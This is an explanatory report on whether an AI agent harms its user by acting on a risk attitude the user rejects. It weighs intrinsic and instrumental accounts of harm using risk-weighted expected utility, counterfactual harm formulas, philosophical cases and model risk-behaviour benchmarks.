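# Does an AI agent harm its user by taking risks the user would reject? Intrinsic and instrumental accounts

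## The question and the ideas it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user with little supervision. It might invest money, book travel or buy goods, whereas a chatbot would only give advice. Most of these actions have uncertain results, so the agent has to weigh possible bad results against good ones. People weigh them differently even when they want the same things and agree about the odds. A person's risk attitude is the weight they give to the worse and better possible outcomes of a choice, apart from how valuable and probable those outcomes are. Philosophers and economists have studied risk attitudes for decades, and some have also studied which risk attitude to use when choosing for someone else, which AI agents make a practical question. If an agent takes a risk that its user would have refused, does it harm the user, and does the answer depend on how the gamble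 turns out?

### The adviser's lucky bet

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024), a set of three linked papers from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, approaches the question through a human case. A fairly risk-averse person who values money has left their retirement savings with a financial adviser. They find out that the adviser put the savings into an extremely risky bet that could have lost everything. The bet paid off, and the saver now has slightly more money than safer investments would have earned. Has the saver been deprived of anything they value?

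If the saver cares only about money, and caution is just their strategy for getting it, then the adviser doesn't seem to have harmed them, since a different strategy got them the money. But if the saver also dislikes having risks taken with their savings, then the bet itself was something they disvalued, and the fact that it paid off doesn't change that. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish this question from whether the adviser wronged the saver, which may depend on things like informed consent. A harm makes someone worse off in some respect, while a wrong violates a claim they have, whether or not they are worse off. Feeling sure that the adviser behaved badly can easily influence our judgment about whether the saver was harmed.

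A medical case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) has less of this problem. A patient with a life-threatening condition faces two treatments. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by eighteen years and otherwise doesn't shorten it, so the expected loss is 1.8 years. A cautious patient would take the certain loss of two years. Someone else, choosing for that patient, picks the risky treatment, and the patient is lucky and loses nothing. Were the patient's ends served in every sense? A sensible patient might have made the same choice, and on average it was slightly better. Any remaining complaint has to rest on the mismatch between the patient's attitude to risk and the one that settled the choice.

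### Two accounts of the harm

Clatterbuck and colleagues give two accounts of harm to a user in their discussion of AI agent developers. On the intrinsic account, an agent harms me if it "acts on a risk function that I do not endorse", where a risk function is a mathematical rule that expresses a risk attitude. On the instrumental account, an agent harms me if it causes a loss of something of value or exposes me to danger. This account also covers cases where the agent is expected to subject me to "an unreasonable probability of" such a loss.

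The phrase "do not endorse" in the intrinsic account is very broad. A person who has never thought about how to weigh a bad year in the markets against a good one has endorsed no risk function, so the account, read literally, would count nearly every action on that person's behalf as a harm. It is more plausible to read the account narrowly, so that the harm lies in acting on a risk function that the user rejects. The rest of this report uses that narrower reading.

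The other place is the parenthesis, which lets the instrumental account cover risks as well as results. One can apply the account *ex post*, after the outcome is known, or *ex ante*, before it is. This makes the adviser case a less clear test. Judged by the final balance, the saver has lost nothing. But an extremely risky bet with someone's whole retirement seems to carry an unreasonable probability of loss, so a defender of the instrumental account could still call it a harm. A clearer test would use a gamble that is reasonable by some respectable standard but that the user would still turn down.

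The choice of account matters to developers because it affects what their duty of care requires. This is the duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Clatterbuck and colleagues trace its legal form to *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the British case behind the modern law of negligence, and they think the reasoning also holds morally. The precautions depend on the harms a product can foreseeably do. A food manufacturer must guard against poisoning its customers, and a maker of bicycle helmets must see that the helmets protect heads. Deciding what precautions to take with an AI agent that spends a user's money first requires deciding what counts as harming the user. If acting on a risk function the user rejects is itself a harm, the duty may extend to calibration, which means fitting the agent to the user so that it predicts and matches the user's choices. If harm is only loss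 or danger, the developer may owe the user good results and sensible limits, but not an agent that matches the user's caution.

### Expected utility and caution

The standard theory of choice under uncertainty gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much the person values it. The expected utility of an option is the average of these numbers, each weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

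In the orthodox theory, a rational person picks the option for which this sum is highest. The sum does not reflect how widely the outcomes are spread. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two bets on a fair coin, with payoffs measured in utility. One wins 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails. The other wins 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, so a person who cares only about expected utility has no reason to prefer either.

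Few people choose like that. In the lottery experiments of the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues summarise, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and only 13% to 29% were risk-neutral. (A risk-neutral person values a gamble at exactly its average payoff.)

But caution about money or goods can have two different sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates them with two coffee drinkers. The first loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The second enjoys every cup as much as the last, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a chance at something very valuable. Offered one cup for certain or a coin toss between two cups and none, both take the one cup. The first does so because of how little a second cup is worth to them, and the second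 because of their attitude to risk.

Orthodox theory represents both drinkers in the same way, by letting each further cup add less utility than the one before. That works for many choices, but not for a pair devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Removing an 89% chance of one million from both options in the first pair leaves the second pair. The removed chance adds the same amount to the expected utility of both options, so it cannot change which is larger. No assignment of utilities to the dollar amounts therefore fits both preferences.

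### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows such preferences. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) describes three ingredients of a decision: the person's utilities, their probabilities, and their attitude to risk. The risk function r(p) represents the attitude to risk, and gives the weight that a probability p of doing at least as well as some level has in the decision. An impossible benefit has no weight and a certain one has full weight, so r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and the weight never falls as the probability rises.

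To use it, rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ up to uₙ. Write P₂ for the probability of getting outcome 2 or better, P₃ for the probability of getting outcome 3 or better, and so on. The risk-weighted expected utility is then

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The sum starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the person is certain to do at least that well. It then adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by the weight the person gives to the probability of doing at least that well. When r(p) = p, the formula becomes ordinary expected utility, and the person is risk-neutral.

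A risk-avoidant person has r(p) below p for every probability between 0 and 1. The usual textbook case is r(p) = p², which gives a one-half chance of an improvement a weight of one quarter. A risk-inclined person has r(p) above p, as with the square root of p. The Stanford Encyclopedia defines the two types by the curvature of r, convex for the risk-avoidant and concave for the risk-inclined, and the inequalities follow from that. The appendix of *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* reverses the labels in its verbal explanation, where it associates powers below one with caution, but its worked example squares the probabilities and gets the right result.

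*Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth 2019) gives the simplest illustration. Alice and Bob both value every cent equally and think a coin is fair. For a bet that pays a dollar on heads, Alice will pay up to 50 cents and Bob only 10. Neither their values nor their beliefs explain the difference. In Buchak's terms, r(½) is 0.5 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob.

When a gamble has several outcomes, each step up in utility gets its own weight. Buchak gives the example of choosing between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failure (utility 1), 50% of moderate success (utility 4), 29% of great success (utility 6) and 1% of amazing success (utility 7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so a risk-neutral person narrowly prefers it. For someone with r(p) = p², it is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, so they clearly prefer the stable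 job. A risk-inclined person with r(p) = √p values the start-up at nearly 4.9.

The theory can also account for the common preferences in both Allais choices. Suppose someone values five million dollars twice as much as one million, and the utility of one million is 1. With r(p) = p², the certain million is worth 1 and the alternative gamble is worth 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, so the person prefers the certain million. In the other pair, the 10% chance of five million is worth 0.02 and the 11% chance of one million is worth 0.0121, so the person prefers the chance of five million.

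Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that decision theory does not need a separate risk function, because the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. One way to attempt this is to describe outcomes more finely, so that winning nothing after turning down a sure million counts as a worse outcome than simply winning nothing. The dispute continues, and Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, develops Buchak's theory further. For the question about AI agents, the attraction of a separate risk function is mostly practical. It allows one to describe a user and an agent who agree on what money is worth and on the odds, and differ only in their attitude to risk.

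### One choice, two risk functions

Suppose a user has some money to invest for a year, and its value to the user is linear, so each extra unit matters as much as the last. This rules out cases like the coffee drinker's, where another cup is worth less because the drinker has had enough. The safe option pays 110. The risky option pays 180 or 60, with equal chances.

For a risk-neutral agent the risky option is worth the average of 180 and 60, which is 120, and the agent gambles. For a user with r(p) = p² it is worth

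60 + r(½) × (180 − 60) = 60 + 0.25 × 120 = 90

and the user would take the 110. Another way to see the same figure is that the user gives the bad outcome a weight of three quarters and the good one a weight of one quarter. Easwaran puts the general point neatly: the weight of an outcome depends on its own probability and also on the probability of getting something strictly better.

This user values a gamble worth 120 on average at only 90, and so would give up a quarter of the expected payoff to avoid the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that risk premiums between 20% and 50% are common in experiments, so this level of caution is ordinary. The disagreement would also arise with less caution, since anyone who gives an even chance a weight below about 0.42 will prefer the safe option here. The user with r(p) = p² would prefer the gamble if the chance of getting 180 rose above roughly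 65%.

The agent in the example is also realistic, with some qualifications. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on even-odds gambles of the same shape, with payoffs 50% below and 50% above the average, at stakes from $10 to $10 million. The safe option in the example is about 8% below the gamble's average payoff, so a model would gamble if its risk premium is smaller than that. Based on the measured premiums, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick would gamble at every stake, as would GPT-5.6 Sol, though only just at the highest stakes. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would gamble with small sums, where their premium was about 5%, and choose the safe option with very large ones, where it was about 15%. Claude Sonnet 5 would choose the safe option at every stake. Only Sonnet 5, and only at $10 million, came close to the 25% premium of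 the user in the example.

Those models were not playing on anyone's behalf. In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to choose for a human by estimating what the person would prefer. The choice was between a sure number of tokens and a coin toss for 20 tokens or none. Five of the models became more cautious than when they played for themselves, and four did not change. The most cautious model, Kimi K3, switched to the sure amount at about 7.8 tokens, while a person with r(p) = p² would take any sure amount above 5.

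GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were close to risk-neutral on most of the realistic scenarios, but they became strongly risk-averse when the researchers described a pension fund for teachers. An off-the-shelf agent may well gamble where its user would not, but we should be least confident of this when the agent is managing retirement savings.

### What one can say about the gamble

Suppose the agent gambles and wins. The user has 180, which is 70 more than the safe option would have given. A defender of the instrumental account who judges *ex post* finds no loss and so no harm. On the intrinsic account there is still a harm, because the agent acted on a risk function that the user rejects. The user may still be better off overall, since a harm is a setback in some respect and the extra 70 may more than make up for it.

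If the gamble loses, the user has 60, which is 50 less than the option they would have chosen. The user is then harmed on both accounts. On the instrumental account, the harm is the shortfall of 50. A defender of the intrinsic account can count that shortfall too, along with the gamble itself, which was imposed on the user however the coin fell.

Before the result is in, the user has neither gained 70 nor lost 50. They have a gamble they value at 90 in place of a sum of 110. By the user's own ranking that is a setback of 20, since a user already holding the safe option would pay up to 20 to avoid having it swapped for the gamble. By the agent's ranking, the same swap is a gain of 10. Whether the user is worse off at this moment therefore depends on whose risk function we use, and the coin, the payoffs and the value of money to the user don't determine that. A defender of the instrumental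 account has to ask instead whether an even chance of ending up 50 short is an unreasonable risk. The user's rejection of it doesn't settle the matter, because on this account a rejected risk may still be reasonable.

The 20 is a judgement about prospects, and once the coin has landed on the 180 there are no prospects left to judge. Treating the 20 as the size of the harm that the intrinsic account posits would therefore be a mistake, or would at least need an argument. The example stipulates that outcomes matter to the user only for the money in them, so 180 won by an unwanted gamble is worth exactly as much as 180 from any other source. Anyone who thinks the lucky user was harmed must hold either that the stipulation leaves out something the user values, such as not being gambled with, or that a person can be harmed in ways that are not reflected in how they value outcomes. Clatterbuck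 and colleagues lean towards the first option. They say that the intrinsic view fits best with building risk attitudes into the utilities themselves, and they keep the two apart mainly for clarity. Buchak treats a risk attitude as a way of pursuing ends, which fits more easily with the instrumental account.

### Rules for choosing and kinds of agent

Thoma distinguishes three rules for making risky choices on another person's behalf. Under the deferential rule, the chooser uses the other person's risk attitude, or a best guess at it after reasonable efforts to find out. Under the permissive rule, the chooser may use any reasonable risk attitude, including their own. Under the required rule, an outside standard fixes the risk attitude, whatever either person thinks.

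In the example, deference means taking the 110. The permissive rule allows either option if both risk functions are reasonable. Under the required rule, the agent must gamble if the standard is risk neutrality, but will probably have to take the 110 if the standard is the most cautious reasonable attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues match the intrinsic account with deference and the instrumental account with the permissive and required rules. The match is loose, since respect for a user's autonomy might be a reason to defer on either account.

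They draw a parallel contrast between two ways of building an agent. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's risk attitude, much as an executor carries out the wishes of the person who died. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude that its developer sets or limits. The model for the tool is the short menu of retirement portfolios that an investment firm offers. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce one from the broker Charles Schwab, in which the conservative portfolio holds 30% in stocks, the moderate one 60% and the aggressive one 80%. Savers can pick the portfolio nearest to their own risk attitude, but they can't choose all stocks or all bonds.

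## The instrumental account: harm as loss or exposure to danger

A saver who has to settle for a slightly riskier portfolio than they would like may complain, but many people would say that nothing bad has happened to them unless the markets fall. The instrumental account is based on this intuition. It holds that harm depends only on what the user lost or how much danger the agent put them in.

### Worse off than otherwise

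The counterfactual comparative account is the usual way to make this precise. It holds that an act harms a person if and only if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition. "Better off" can mean better off on balance or only in some respect. A surgeon who saves a patient's life but leaves a scar harms the patient in one respect, but not on balance.

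The account is appealing partly because it gives a way to measure harm as well as detect it. The size of a harm is the difference between how well off the person is and how well off they would have been. This fits the law of compensation, where damages usually aim to put victims where they would have been without the wrong. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, note that courts and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement of tort law. The account also suits a developer who wants to check an agent's record, because the harm can be calculated without asking how the user feels about risk. In the savings example, the user would have taken a safe 110 and the agent's gamble left them with 60, so the harm is 50.

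But judging whether the gamble harmed the user requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, and "without it" is vague because an agent that hadn't gambled would have done something else with the money. Suppose the user began with 100 and has 60 after the losing gamble, but would have had 110 with the safe option. They have lost 40 compared with where they started and 50 compared with the safe option. If the agent's only alternative was a different gamble that also lost, the user may be no worse off than they would have been otherwise.

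To discuss whether failing to benefit someone is a harm, philosophers usually use an example in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so a simple reading of the comparative account implies that Batman has harmed him, which seems wrong. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, point out that the judgement changes if Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs at the start of every season. They make the same point about tips. A waiter who gets no tip has arguably been harmed in the United States, but the same waiter would not be harmed in a country where nobody expects tips.

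One response is to accept that every claim of harm contains a comparison, often unspoken. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, analyses harm as being caused to be worse off relative to some contrast. Another response, from Justin Klocksiem, is to distinguish there being a harm from an agent's having done harm, so that Robin may be worse off in the relevant sense even though Batman did nothing to him. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg reply in *Doing Harm* that this distinction raises several problems. It would also be of limited use with AI agents, because users employ them to do things. A financial agent that leaves the money idle can't be excused on the ground that it did nothing, as a bystander could.

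A third response changes the baseline to the person's earlier condition, as *What it means for an event to harm* proposes. On this view, Robin has suffered no harm because he has no fewer clubs than before. People read account statements the same way, seeing anything above the original 100 as success. But the view fits badly with cases where the agent had a job to do. If a user tells an agent to buy a safe bond and the agent forgets, the user still has their 100 but seems to have a complaint about the 10 the bond would have earned.

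For an agent acting on someone's behalf, I think the natural baseline is... what the user would have chosen.

In the savings example, the user would otherwise have had the safe 110. The user's risk attitude matters even on the instrumental account, but only because it determines which option they would have had. A developer who knew which option that was some other way could ignore the user's risk attitude.

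### Forgone gains

In the reverse case, the user is risk-inclined and would have taken a gamble that would have paid 180, but the agent takes the safe 110. The user is 10 better off than at the start but 70 worse off than if they had gambled. On the comparative account, with the user's own choice as the baseline, the agent's caution has harmed them by 70, but with a historical baseline there is no harm.

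Clatterbuck and colleagues argue for counting the missing 70. They imagine a financial planner who is more cautious than the client. The client can't complain about the danger to their original investment, which is lower than they would have accepted. But the client also has a lower chance of a high payoff, and future income is the same kind of good as past income. Courts compensate actual losses more readily than missed opportunities, but Clatterbuck and colleagues cite work that attributes this practice to risk aversion. If that is right, a developer who treats losses as harms and missed gains as mere disappointments has already adopted a cautious attitude to risk.

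An agent doesn't harm its user every time it forgoes a gain, however. With hindsight, another fund nearly always did better, so the comparison has to be limited to options the user would have chosen or was entitled to expect. Even with that limit, a developer can't avoid causing harm simply by making agents cautious. In the savings example, a bold agent leaves a cautious user 50 short half the time, and a cautious agent leaves a bold user 70 short half the time.

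### Losses that would have happened anyway

The comparative account also has trouble with pre-emption, where one cause produces a loss that another would otherwise have produced. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He would have died anyway, so on the comparative account the heart attack seems not to have harmed him. Similarly, suppose the agent's gamble loses the user 50, but a thief would have stolen 50 from the user if the agent had chosen the safe investment. The user is no poorer than they would have been with the safe investment, but it is hard to believe that the agent did them no harm.

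Beckers and colleagues borrow a solution from the study of causation. They ask what would have happened without the act while holding some other facts fixed. The cannonball did not actually kill Batman, so we hold that fixed, remove the heart attack, and find that he lives. Likewise, the thief took nothing. If we hold that fixed and remove the gamble, the user has 110, so the gamble caused the loss. Pre-emption is therefore a problem for the simple comparative formula, but it gives no reason to abandon the idea that harm is loss.

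### Judging the outcome or the exposure

This outcome version of the account counts only losses that have happened, so a winning gamble harms nobody. Suppose an agent makes the same bet for two users, on separate coin flips. One ends up with 60 and the other with 180, and the agent has harmed only the first. Harm then depends on luck, but a defender can accept this because "harm" describes what happened to the user, and we can still distrust an agent whose bets happened to pay off.

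Developers can also use the outcome version before the result is known. The toss carries an even chance of losing 50, so the expected harm is 25. A developer can try to lower expected harm across many decisions without claiming that any winning bet was a harm.

On the exposure version, an unreasonable probability of loss is also a harm, so the adviser's lucky bet can count as one. This matches many people's reaction to the case, but the verdict depends on which probabilities are unreasonable. Driving always exposes other people to some danger, and we accept most of it. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that driving 30 miles per hour over the limit is reckless and ask whether driving 15 over is too. They think the answer for AI agents will depend on the stakes and the kind of task, and they offer no general test.

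Any test of whether a risk is reasonable must assume some attitude to risk. An even chance of ending up 50 short is reasonable by a risk-neutral standard, because the gamble is worth 120 on average, more than the sure 110. Using the developer's attitude would be strange, since whether a user was harmed would then depend on the company's attitude to risk. If we use the user's attitude, the gamble is unreasonable for the cautious user, who values it at only 90. But then the exposure version gives much the same results as the intrinsic account. The two would still differ over an agent that is too cautious, since taking the sure 110 exposes the user to no loss unless forgone gains count as losses.

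That leaves a public standard, like a speed limit, that allows a range of risk attitudes and treats gambles outside that range as dangerous. This seems to fit the instrumental account best. An agent that takes a gamble within the range and wins would not have harmed its user, even if the user would have rejected the gamble. But facts about losses alone don't set the limits of the range. Someone has to decide how much caution users in general may expect, and people with different risk attitudes will disagree about that too.

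### Is a risk of harm itself a harm?

The exposure version also has to show that exposure is bad for the person exposed, and not merely a sign that the agent is careless. Philosophers and lawyers have debated this mostly through cases of pure risk. Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, defines a pure risk as one that never leads to the harmful event and that the potential victim never knows about. A winning gamble that the user never hears of would be an example.

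Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, holds that risk can be a harm in its own right. One way to support this is by symmetry with benefits. A person who is given a lottery ticket has gained something of value even before the draw. If a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, a chance of a harm ought to be a harm. The obvious objection is that the ticket has value only because it might win. Once it has lost, its owner is no better off for having had it, and a danger that has passed likewise seems to leave no harm.

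The legal philosopher Stephen Perry denies that risk is a harm. As the student law journal Lex Loci (2013) summarises his argument, to harm someone is to set back one of their interests, such as their interest in physical health. If the world is deterministic, it is already settled whether a given exposure will end in injury. With full information, we could tell which exposures will injure someone, and the rest would set back no interest. On this view, talk of risk only reflects our ignorance. Finkelstein answers that the argument matters only if outcomes are the only harms that deserve compensation. That is a fair reply to someone who assumes they are, but it gives no positive reason to think that any other kind of harm deserves compensation.

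A related worry is about risk as a frequency, meaning the share of similar cases that end badly. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that imposing a risk in this sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if those require harm. A frequency describes a class of cases, and each person belongs to many classes. The same investment might have failed for 5% of all savers and for 20% of savers who bought in the same month, and it isn't clear why either number would describe something that happened to a particular saver.

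John Oberdiek's *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012) argues that a risk does damage by taking away options. If someone hides a trap on a path, a walker who takes another route suffers no injury, but the path is no longer a safe option for them. Living autonomously requires a range of acceptable options, so the trap makes the walker's life less autonomous even if they never find out about it. The main objection is that an option may be no real loss if nobody would have used it or if it would have turned out safe.

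The argument is more convincing in the money case than in the walker's. A user with a guaranteed 110 at the end of the year can promise 110 to a landlord or a builder. A user with an even chance of ending up with only 60 can't safely promise more than 60. If they turn down a flat because of this, they have lost something even if the gamble later wins. But this loss also counts on the ordinary comparative account. If the user had no plans for the money and never knew about the gamble, it is harder to say what they have lost.

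*When the Risk of Harm Harms* (Placani 2017) defends the narrower claim that a risk can be both a wrong and a harm when someone intentionally imposes it on a person without their consent. Limiting the claim to intentional risks avoids implying that every passing car harms us. But the same chance of loss would then be a harm when someone intends it and perhaps not otherwise, even though the intention doesn't change the victim's prospects. Intention seems more relevant to whether the act was a wrong than to whether it was a harm. To apply the claim to AI agents, we would also have to decide whether an agent intends anything, and whether a user who hands over their savings has consented to the bets it makes.

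Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, raises a general objection to views of this kind: a harm has to interfere with the victim's interests, and a risk doesn't. Suppose a drunk driver narrowly misses a pedestrian who never notices. The risk consists either in what someone had reason to believe, if it is subjective, or in a fact about probabilities, if it is objective. Rowe argues that neither interferes with the pedestrian's interests. Rowe allows that the driver may still have acted wrongly. But if risk isn't a harm, we might have to give up the legal idea that compensation requires a loss.

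Stefánsson replies that pure objective risk can be a harm if we understand objective probability in the right way. In his example, Beth has an undetected heart condition that could kill her under enough stress, but she never meets such stress and never learns of the condition. It is easier here to think that something is wrong, because the risk comes from a real feature of her body. An account of probability that treats risks as real features of the world might extend this judgment to other cases. But we may be reacting to the bad heart, which is a defect in itself, and a coin toss involves no such defect.

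Bowen (2021), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, imagines a woman whose housemate plays Russian roulette on her while she sleeps. A strong reaction to this case doesn't settle whether the risk harmed her. He argues that risk is either never harmful or harmful in only a few of the cases where it matters morally. Either way, its moral importance must come from something other than harm, so we can condemn the housemate, or the reckless adviser, without first showing that the lucky victim was worse off.

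Risk might also be bad for people because they don't want it. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes the claim that risk has harmful consequences from the claim that it is itself a reduction in well-being, through a frustrated preference or a setback to autonomy. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends a version of the second claim, on which exposure to an unwanted risk can be a harm, and acknowledges that it is widely unpopular. This may be the most promising way to explain how a gamble could harm someone who gains from it. But the explanation appeals to what the user wants, which brings it close to the intrinsic account. A defender of the instrumental account has a stronger case with the outcome version, which treats exposure as a reason for precautions.

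Developers could be made to pay for imposing risks even if we haven't settled whether exposure to risk is itself a harm. David McCarthy has suggested holding people liable for imposing risks, and *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, by Handfield and Pisciotta, defends the idea against objections from Perry and Arthur Ripstein. One scheme would charge a developer 25, the expected harm, for every gamble like the one in the savings example. Over many gambles, this would cost about as much as paying 50 for every loss, whether or not the winning gambles harmed anyone.

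### A formula for counterfactual harm

The two most developed formal definitions of harm for AI systems both appeared in 2022. Richens and colleagues begin with a default action, which serves as the baseline. Their measure of the harm done by an action, once we know the result, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the agent's action, x is the circumstances, y is the result, and U is the user's utility. The sum runs over the results y* that the default action ā might have had. Each term is the amount by which the user would have been better off with y* than with y, or zero if they would not have been, multiplied by the probability of y* given everything we now know.

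With the safe option as the default, losing the gamble causes a harm of 110 − 60 = 50. Winning it causes no harm and a benefit of 70. Before the toss, the expected harm is 25 and the expected benefit is 35. The difference of 10 is also the difference between the two options' average payoffs. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default.

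The formula can distinguish between options with the same spread of results. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% survive. But half of those killed by treatment 2 would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1, while treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero. Similarly, a new fund does no harm by this measure if it falls only when the user's old fund would have fallen at least as far, but a fund with the same range of returns does harm if it falls at other times.

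Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm, so that the agent maximises U − λh, where λ is its harm aversion. In the savings example the gamble scores 120 − 25λ and the safe option scores 110, so the agent gambles if λ is below 0.4. At λ = 1.2 the gamble scores 90, which is its value to the cautious user, so λ may seem able to stand in for the user's risk function.

It can't, because λ favors whichever option is the default. Suppose the user's money is already in the gamble, and the agent is considering moving it to safety. With the gamble as the default, moving the money has an expected harm of 35, since half the time the user misses out on 70. The safe option now scores 110 − 35λ, which is below the gamble's 120 for any positive λ. So the agent leaves the money in the gamble however averse to harm it is, even though the cautious user would give up 20 to get it out.

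Richens and colleagues' investment example shows how penalising harm differs from penalising variance. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the guaranteed $10. It enlarges the investment if the penalty is small and cancels it if the penalty is larger. An assistant that penalises harm, with the unchanged investment as the default, never cancels. It adds the $10 if the harm penalty λ is above about 11.9.

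Richens and colleagues take this to favour harm aversion, because the variance-averse assistant treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. That is an advantage if Alice is content with the risk she chose. But below that threshold, the harm-averse assistant multiplies her investment by 20, even when it weights harms more than 12 times as heavily as benefits. She then has a roughly 16% chance of a negative return, 20 times as large as it would otherwise have been. So an assistant can avoid harm in this sense and still take risks that would alarm many users.

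An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that scores only actions and their results, including one learned from users' ratings, will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, even if the agent retrains. The theorem shows that such a change exists, not that it is likely, but it gives developers a reason to model what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Doing so can greatly reduce harm. In the paper's model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%.

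### A definition based on causes

Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility, d, in place of a default action. On their definition, an act that led to outcome o harms a person if two conditions hold:

- H1: u(o) < d, so the person ends up below the default.
- H2: For some alternative act and some better outcome o′, doing the act rather than the alternative caused o rather than o′.

What they call strict harm has a third condition, H3, which requires that the alternative would not in fact have left the person even worse off.

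If the default in the savings example is 110, the losing gamble meets all three conditions, since it leaves the user with 60 when the safe option would have given them 110. The winning gamble does not meet H1, because 180 is above the default. The default also determines whether a forgone gain is a harm. If the agent plays safe when the gamble would have won, the user has 110, which is not a harm if the default is 110 but is one if the user was entitled to expect more. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a merit, because people who disagree about harm can see that they disagree about the default.

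Their main AI example concerns a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. It will crash in 8 seconds, but its designers allow a driver 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob, and injures him. Bob would have been injured more severely if the car had done nothing. If those were the only two options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says he could have avoided the crash if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding this third option to the model makes the act a strict harm. The saver could make a similar complaint, since an investment agent usually has time to ask.

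The two groups have criticised each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient with a rare and severe allergy. If prescribing that medicine is the default action, Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that the right comparison here is with no treatment.

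Their own objection is that a default utility can hide losses. Suppose a thief takes money from Bob and a colleague replaces it. Bob never ends up with less than he expected, so the theft does not satisfy H1. An investment agent could exploit the same gap. If it wins 180 and then wastes 10 on fees, the user still has 170, which is above a default of 110, so the waste does not count as a harm. With Richens and colleagues' formula, we can make "no fees" the default action and get a harm of 10. That result seems more useful for auditing an agent's separate decisions.

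In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues also extend their definition to amounts of harm. They argue that when an act might harm many people, it isn't always right to add up the individual harms weighted by their probabilities. This would matter to a developer whose agent makes the same bet for a million users, because the average loss might be small even though a few users are ruined.

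### Newer definitions

Later work adapts these ideas to learning systems. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines expected harm relative to a baseline decision and calculates it with the agent's internal model of the world. An agent with a mistaken model could therefore expect no harm from a decision that is likely to cause it. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two actions and counts a harm whenever the one that is better on average turns out worse for an individual. In the savings example, the gamble is better on average, its harm rate is one half, and each harm has a value of 50.

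Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that counting harms this way can produce a circular ranking of options. They imagine three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible results from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1, with probability 1/6 | 4, with probability 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2, with probability 1/2 | 5, with probability 1/2 |
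| Weak antibiotics | 3, with probability 5/6 | 6, with probability 1/6 |

Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for at least half of patients, and weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for at least half. But no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for at least two thirds. If three funds were related in the same way, an agent could move a user's money twice, with each move at least as likely to benefit the user as to harm them, and leave the money in a fund that would probably do worse than the original.

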